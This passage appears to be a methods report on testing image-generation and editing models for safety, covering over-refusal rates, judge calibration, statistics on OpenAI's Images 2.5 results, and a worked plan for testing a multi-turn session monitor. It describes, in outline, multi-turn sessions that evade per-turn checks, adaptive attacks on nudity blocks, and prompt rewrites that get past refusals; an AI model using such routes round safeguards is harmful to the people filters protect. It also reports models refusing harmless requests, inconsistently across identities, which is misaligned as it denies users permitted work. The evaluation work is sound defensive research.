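A test case for a text-to-image model is usually a single prompt, but instruction-guided editing also requires a picture, so the tester has to separate the effect of what the picture shows from the effect of attaching any picture at all. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured the effect of attaching a picture in chat models that read images, by adding a blank one to harmless prompts. Refusals did not increase for neutral prompts but increased greatly for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. These models answer in text, so image editors may behave differently.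 A simple check is to run each instruction with a blank picture as well.

When testing for multi-turn circumvention, each test case must be a whole session, because a correct verdict on each turn can still miss the harm that the turns produce together. The tester should also count honest users' sessions as whole cases. If a user requests ten pictures for a book and the model refuses one, the refusal rate is only 10%, but the user may not be able to finish the book.

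### Recording more than refusals

Yang and colleagues recorded only refusals with EditSafetyBench. This puts every returned picture in the same category, although some will be harmless and some will not be what the user requested. A fuller record has at least five outcomes, and the meaning of each depends on whether the policy allows the request.

| Outcome | Policy allows the request | Policy forbids the request |
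|---|---|---|
| No image, for a safety reason | Over-refusal | Correct refusal |
| No image, for a technical reason | Run it again | Run it again |
| Acceptable image that follows the request | Success | Probably a wrong label |
| Acceptable image that changes or omits something | Hidden refusal or failed edit | Safe completion or failed edit |
| Violating image | Accidental harm | Missed harm |

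*FVH-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 11 image generators, reports safety refusals as a share of all prompts, counts technical failures separately, and, without considering safety, scores how well each picture matches its request.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) uses the term "soft erasure" for an edit that returns a picture but scores 2 or less out of 5 for making the requested change. A tester needs this score to recognise soft erasure, but cannot tell from it whether the model avoided the change or failed to make it.

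The tester also has to decide whether to divide the number of violating pictures by the number of pictures returned or by the number of requests. Suppose one system refuses 90 of 100 forbidden requests, and 8 of the 10 pictures it returns are violating. Another refuses none of the 100 and returns 40 violating pictures. As a share of returned pictures, the first system's violation rate is twice the second's, at 80% against 40%. As a share of requests, it is a fifth of the second's, at 8% against 40%. The share of requests is the better measure of how much harm reaches users, but the share of returned pictures shows how often a forbidden request produces a violating picture when the system doesn't refuse it.

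*A Safety Report*, a January 2026 comparison of frontier models, found that ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 refused more often than Google's Nano Banana Pro, but the pictures it produced when its filters failed were much more harmful. Nano Banana Pro tended to tone down the request instead. Counting violating pictures would capture only part of this difference, so a judge should also rate how severe each violation is.

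Refusals can also distort tests that aren't about refusal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) measures stereotypes in generated images. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the benchmark's requests, including 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. The two models' average stereotype scores therefore came from different mixes of prompts. Some of the requests for which Nano Banana 2 returned no image were neutral, such as one about the social environment for women in Bangladesh, which it refused all three times.

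### Checking the judge

People can judge a few hundred pictures carefully, but a test with thousands usually needs a model as the judge. The judge's prompt affects the result. Lee and colleagues give their judge the original picture, the edited picture, the editing instruction and a description of the intended result. They tell it to decide by what the edited picture depicts and to use the instruction and description only as context.

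Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the prompt in *OVERT*, a test of over-refusal in image generation. They argue that a picture involving privacy or discrimination can look harmless until one reads its prompt. Three models judged each picture together with its prompt, by majority vote. However, a judge may rate a harmless picture as harmful because the prompt is alarming, which would hide successful safe completions. Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran the judges without the prompt, and other testers could do the same.

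The judge should also be independent of the safeguard. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a nudity detector to steer the image model away from nudity. If the same detector also judged the results, it would miss whatever it had missed during generation. The researchers added two other judges. One of them, GPT-4o, declined to score some of the unsafe images, and the researchers counted those images as unsafe. Leaving them out would have removed some of the clearest violations from the results.

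Running a judge several times, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0, reduces its random errors but not the ones it makes every time. Testers can find those only by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. Overall agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 1% of pictures violate the policy, a judge that calls every picture acceptable agrees with people 99% of the time but misses every violation.

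The tester should instead estimate the judge's recall, s, and its false-positive rate, f. People have to review some of the pictures that the judge passed, because reviewing only its flags cannot reveal what it missed. If the true share of violating pictures is t, the judge will report

observed share = t × s + (1 − t) × f

which rearranges to

t = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violating pictures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. If it flags 1.64% of all pictures, the true share of violating pictures is about 0.72%. If it flags 1.09%, the true share is about 0.10%. When real violations are rare, a judge that is excellent for most purposes can therefore be wrong about most of the pictures it flags. For results near 1%, people should review every picture the judge flags.

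### OVERT and the cost of refusing

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure whether systems that stop more harm also refuse more harmless requests. For most categories, they started from harmless text requests likely to make overcautious chatbots refuse. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn these into image prompts and remove those it classified as harmful. They then ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, an open model, and kept the ones it refused often enough. This left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, and the researchers also made 1,785 harmful counterparts.

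The table gives results for a sample of 1,800 benign prompts and the full harmful set, except for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which the researchers tested by hand on 100 prompts per category. A response counts as safe if it is a refusal or an acceptable picture.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
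| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The last two columns differ because some harmful prompts produced harmless pictures. Stable Diffusion refused almost nothing, yet about one in six harmful prompts led to an acceptable picture.

Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the results in exactly the same order. They presumably calculated it across groups of categories, because the five averages in the table give only 0.7. The trade-off doesn't always hold. Through the API, DALL·E 3 refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones.

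DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of benign prompts through the API and 51.7% in ChatGPT. For prompts about individuals' privacy, the rates were 7.5% and 88.0%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters in ChatGPT because it serves the general public. A published refusal rate therefore applies only to the product and settings tested, and a developer who builds on an API cannot rely on figures from the chat version.

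These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see because the researchers selected prompts that tend to provoke refusals. Some of the refusals counted as mistakes may also have been correct. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 5 of the 68 self-harm prompts that Gemini had labelled benign to be harmful (7.4%). DALL·E 3 refused 9.0% of the benign self-harm prompts through the API. If it refused all the mislabelled ones, most of its measured over-refusal in that category came from labelling errors.

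Labels also depend on the policy. OVERT labels educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable, so a model would score badly if it followed a company policy that forbids such images. Cheng and colleagues show that a developer can generate a version of the test for a different policy, such as one that allows only works by authors who have died. This is better than using the original labels, though people would need to check the new ones.

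The researchers also tried rewriting benign prompts to avoid refusals. In ChatGPT, this reduced refusals in the illegal-activities category from 74.0% to 3.0%, but people judged that only 44.0% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate the improvement.

### Newer evidence on over-refusal

Companies have since replaced the models OVERT tested. There is less evidence about over-refusal in editing images than in generating them from text. EditSafetyBench measures over-refusal in editing most directly, and it found rates of 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT.

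Researchers have also encountered refusals in recent studies of other topics. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. One prompt is little evidence of how often the model refuses, but a filter may wrongly block requests like this because of a word or two.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked image systems to alter portraits so that the people appeared to belong to different groups. GPT refused more often when the request named a gay identity than a straight one, and requests naming Asian or Hispanic identities drew more refusals than those naming Black or White ones. A company might reasonably refuse all such requests because they invite stereotypes, but refusing them at different rates is harder to defend. An overall average would hide the difference,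 so an over-refusal test should include the same harmless request with different identities and report the results for each identity separately.

OpenAI published general over-refusal rates in March 2025. For the launch of image generation in GPT-4o, it ran its full set of safeguards on three collections of requests.

| Test set | Violating image produced | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---|
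| Red-teamers' conversations | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic adversarial conversations | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The same system wrongly refused 17.0% of allowed requests in one test and 0.7% in another. The lower rate is probably the best guide to what ordinary users experienced, but OpenAI used only text prompts in that test, so the rate may not hold for edits to uploaded photographs. Violating images were more common in the same test, at 6.8%, and OpenAI did not explain why. The prompts came from across its safety categories, so 6.8% is not an estimate of the share of all ChatGPT images that violate its policies.

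OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no comparable over-refusal rate. Neither reports a multi-turn test, so it is unclear how much less effective the safeguards would be in a long editing session than on single prompts, if at all.

### Did Images 2.5 become safer?

In September 2026, OpenAI compared Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5, with Images 2.0, using prompts designed to produce violating pictures.

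| System | Acceptable image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

OpenAI calculated that neither model's rate of violating images has a statistically significant difference from that of Images 2.0, overall or in any category, even though Sunburst's rate is a third lower.

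OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two systems that receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which exactly one system fails. If the systems are equally safe, each should account for about half of these failures, just as a fair coin should land heads about half the time. The chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way is 6.25%, and for six tosses it is 3.1%. A system that fixes five failures and introduces none therefore doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

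Some categories, such as extremism, provide little evidence for comparing the models. Images 2.0 showed a violating picture for 2.56% of the extremism prompts, and both newer models did so for 0%. If the category contains only 39 prompts, as the percentages suggest, 2.56% is a single picture. With the same failure rate as Images 2.0, Sunburst would still have a 36% chance of no failures in 39 attempts.

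The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with four violating pictures from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. A difference of three pictures is too small to establish an improvement, though it could reflect a real one in an important category.

The overall rates are consistent with 51, 44 and 34 violating pictures from 3,112 prompts, the number of prompts in the April test of Images 2.0. If those counts are right, at most about nine prompts led to a shown violation on both Images 2.0 and Sunburst, because a larger overlap would have made the difference between their rates statistically significant. Most of the failures would then have come from different prompts. Chance probably has a large effect on which prompts get through, so running each prompt several times would give a more stable comparison.

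OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 independent prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1.64% and 1.09%. Repeated runs would help somewhat less than new prompts but would be easier to produce.

The significant overall changes were in the other two columns, where both new models produced more acceptable pictures and had fewer requests blocked. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number. Twelve were significant, while about three could have appeared so by chance. The evidence therefore supports a modest improvement in how often the system answers a provocative prompt with an acceptable picture, but it does not establish that fewer violating pictures reach users.

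### Fixed prompts and changing ones

OpenAI used a fixed test, in which each system received the same prompts regardless of how it responded. In an adaptive test, the tester uses earlier responses to choose what to try next. Newer image models from OpenAI and Google did worse than their predecessors in an adaptive test by the security company White Circle in autumn 2026, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*.

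Both kinds of result can be correct, because a fixed test measures the average failure rate on a set of prompts, while an adaptive test searches for the prompts on which the system fails most often. Suppose an old system fails on any forbidden prompt with a probability of 1.64%, while a new one always fails on 1% of forbidden prompts and never on the rest. In a fixed test, the failure rate falls from 1.64% to 1%. But a tester who learns to recognise the prompts in that 1% can succeed every time, whereas no forbidden prompt works on the old system more than 1.64% of the time.

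A fixed prompt set can also become easier for a developer's systems over time. If the developer trains its checks on cases similar to the failures, results on those prompts may improve more than results on other prompts. The set can also become outdated as the image model improves. A more capable model may carry out unusual requests that an older model misunderstood, and a set written for the older model may contain few such requests.

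Counting rules can add to the disagreement. If a system fails independently on 1% of pictures, a tester who generates three pictures per attempt and counts the attempt as a success when any of them is a violation will report a success rate of almost 3%.

Fixed tests are better for checking whether an update made a model worse, because a developer can repeat them exactly. Results from adaptive tests depend on the tester's skill, time and number of attempts, so two systems can be compared fairly only if these are the same for both. Adaptive tests also usually lack harmless requests, so measuring over-refusal requires a separate test.

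### A worked test for whole sessions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new session monitor is ready to block images. The plan below uses invented results but could be a starting point for a real test.

The developer writes 200 harmful eight-turn sessions, each based on a different idea. In every session, the pictures taken together violate a written policy, although no individual turn does. The team restricts access to the sessions and excludes sexual content involving children, which testers must not generate.

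For every harmful session, the developer writes a harmless counterpart with the same subjects, kinds of upload and number of turns, as Leng and colleagues did with their stories. If the lengths differed, a monitor could score well without detecting harm. For example, if the harmful sessions had eight turns and the harmless ones four, a monitor that stopped every session at turn six would get a perfect score.

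The developer adds 600 ordinary sessions, also eight turns long, such as retouching a holiday photograph or designing a menu. The developer uses these to estimate how often the monitor would disturb typical users, and the matched set to test whether it can make difficult distinctions. A combined average would not describe either group.

The monitor's threshold has to be final before the test starts, so that the developer does not measure false alarms on the same sessions used to set it.

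#### Refusals and retries

The plan needs one rule for what happens after a refusal, because systems with the same first-attempt refusal rate can treat users who retry very differently. Suppose systems A and B each refuse 10% of harmless turns at the first attempt. System A decides at random each time, so after two more attempts only 0.1% of turns remain blocked. System B always gives the same answer, so 10% remain blocked.

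*Physiognomy Revisited* repeated each request five times and found that Gemini refused less often than GPT but more consistently. GPT sometimes refused and sometimes carried out the same request. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, some refusals also disappeared when the researchers tried again.

The developer could resend a refused turn unchanged up to twice and report both the first and final responses. Harmful sessions must follow the same rule, since each retry is another chance for a forbidden request to succeed. The developer should count technical errors separately. Yang and colleagues reran failed requests up to three times, which removed all technical errors for Gemini and GPT.

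#### The turn of detection

Before the test, people who do not know what the monitor decided mark the turn at which each harmful session would first violate the policy. Suppose the results for the 200 harmful sessions are as follows.

| Result with the monitor on | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the user received the violating result | 150 |
| Stopped after the user received it | 20 |
| Never stopped, violating result completed | 14 |
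| Never stopped, but the model failed to draw the result | 16 |

If a tester counts every stopped session, recall is 85%, but in 20 of those 170 sessions the user already had the violating result when the session stopped. Counting every session without a violating result instead gives 83%, which includes 16 sessions where the monitor did nothing and the image model happened to fail.

The developer should also report how early in a session the monitor acted. If most alarms come at turn two, the developer should check whether the monitor is reacting to a sensitive subject rather than to the combined effect of the requests.

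#### Whether the model could have done it

To measure the monitor's effect, the developer runs the same harmful sessions in a closed test environment with the monitor off. Suppose the image model completes the violating result in 160 of them. With the monitor on, users received that result in 34 sessions (20 that the monitor stopped too late and 14 that it missed). The monitor therefore prevented 126 of 160 completions, or 79%. With samples of this size, the true figure is plausibly between about 72% and 84%.

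An outside tester can't switch the monitor off, but can use the harmless counterparts to check whether the model is able to produce the images such sessions ask for. Scoring how well each picture follows its instruction helps with this check, and also reveals harmless sessions that the monitor never stopped but in which the system left out part of what the user wanted without saying so.

#### Why 600 ordinary sessions

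Suppose the monitor raises no false alarm in any of the ordinary sessions. This does not mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.5% with the usual 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 598, or about 600 sessions. As an approximation, zero events in n cases support a rate below 3/n.

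Even a few false alarms increase the number considerably.

| False alarms found | Sessions needed to support a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 |
| 1 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 1,260 |

A developer should choose the number of sessions in advance, because adding sessions after each false alarm until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. The 990 harmless picture sets on which Leng and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms were not independent, because they were versions of only 55 stories. If every version of a story always got the same verdict, the result would support a false-alarm rate below about 5%, not 0.3%. The actual bound lies somewhere between the two. For the same reason, the 600 ordinary sessions should come from 600 different users or projects, not from 60 projects in ten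 styles each.
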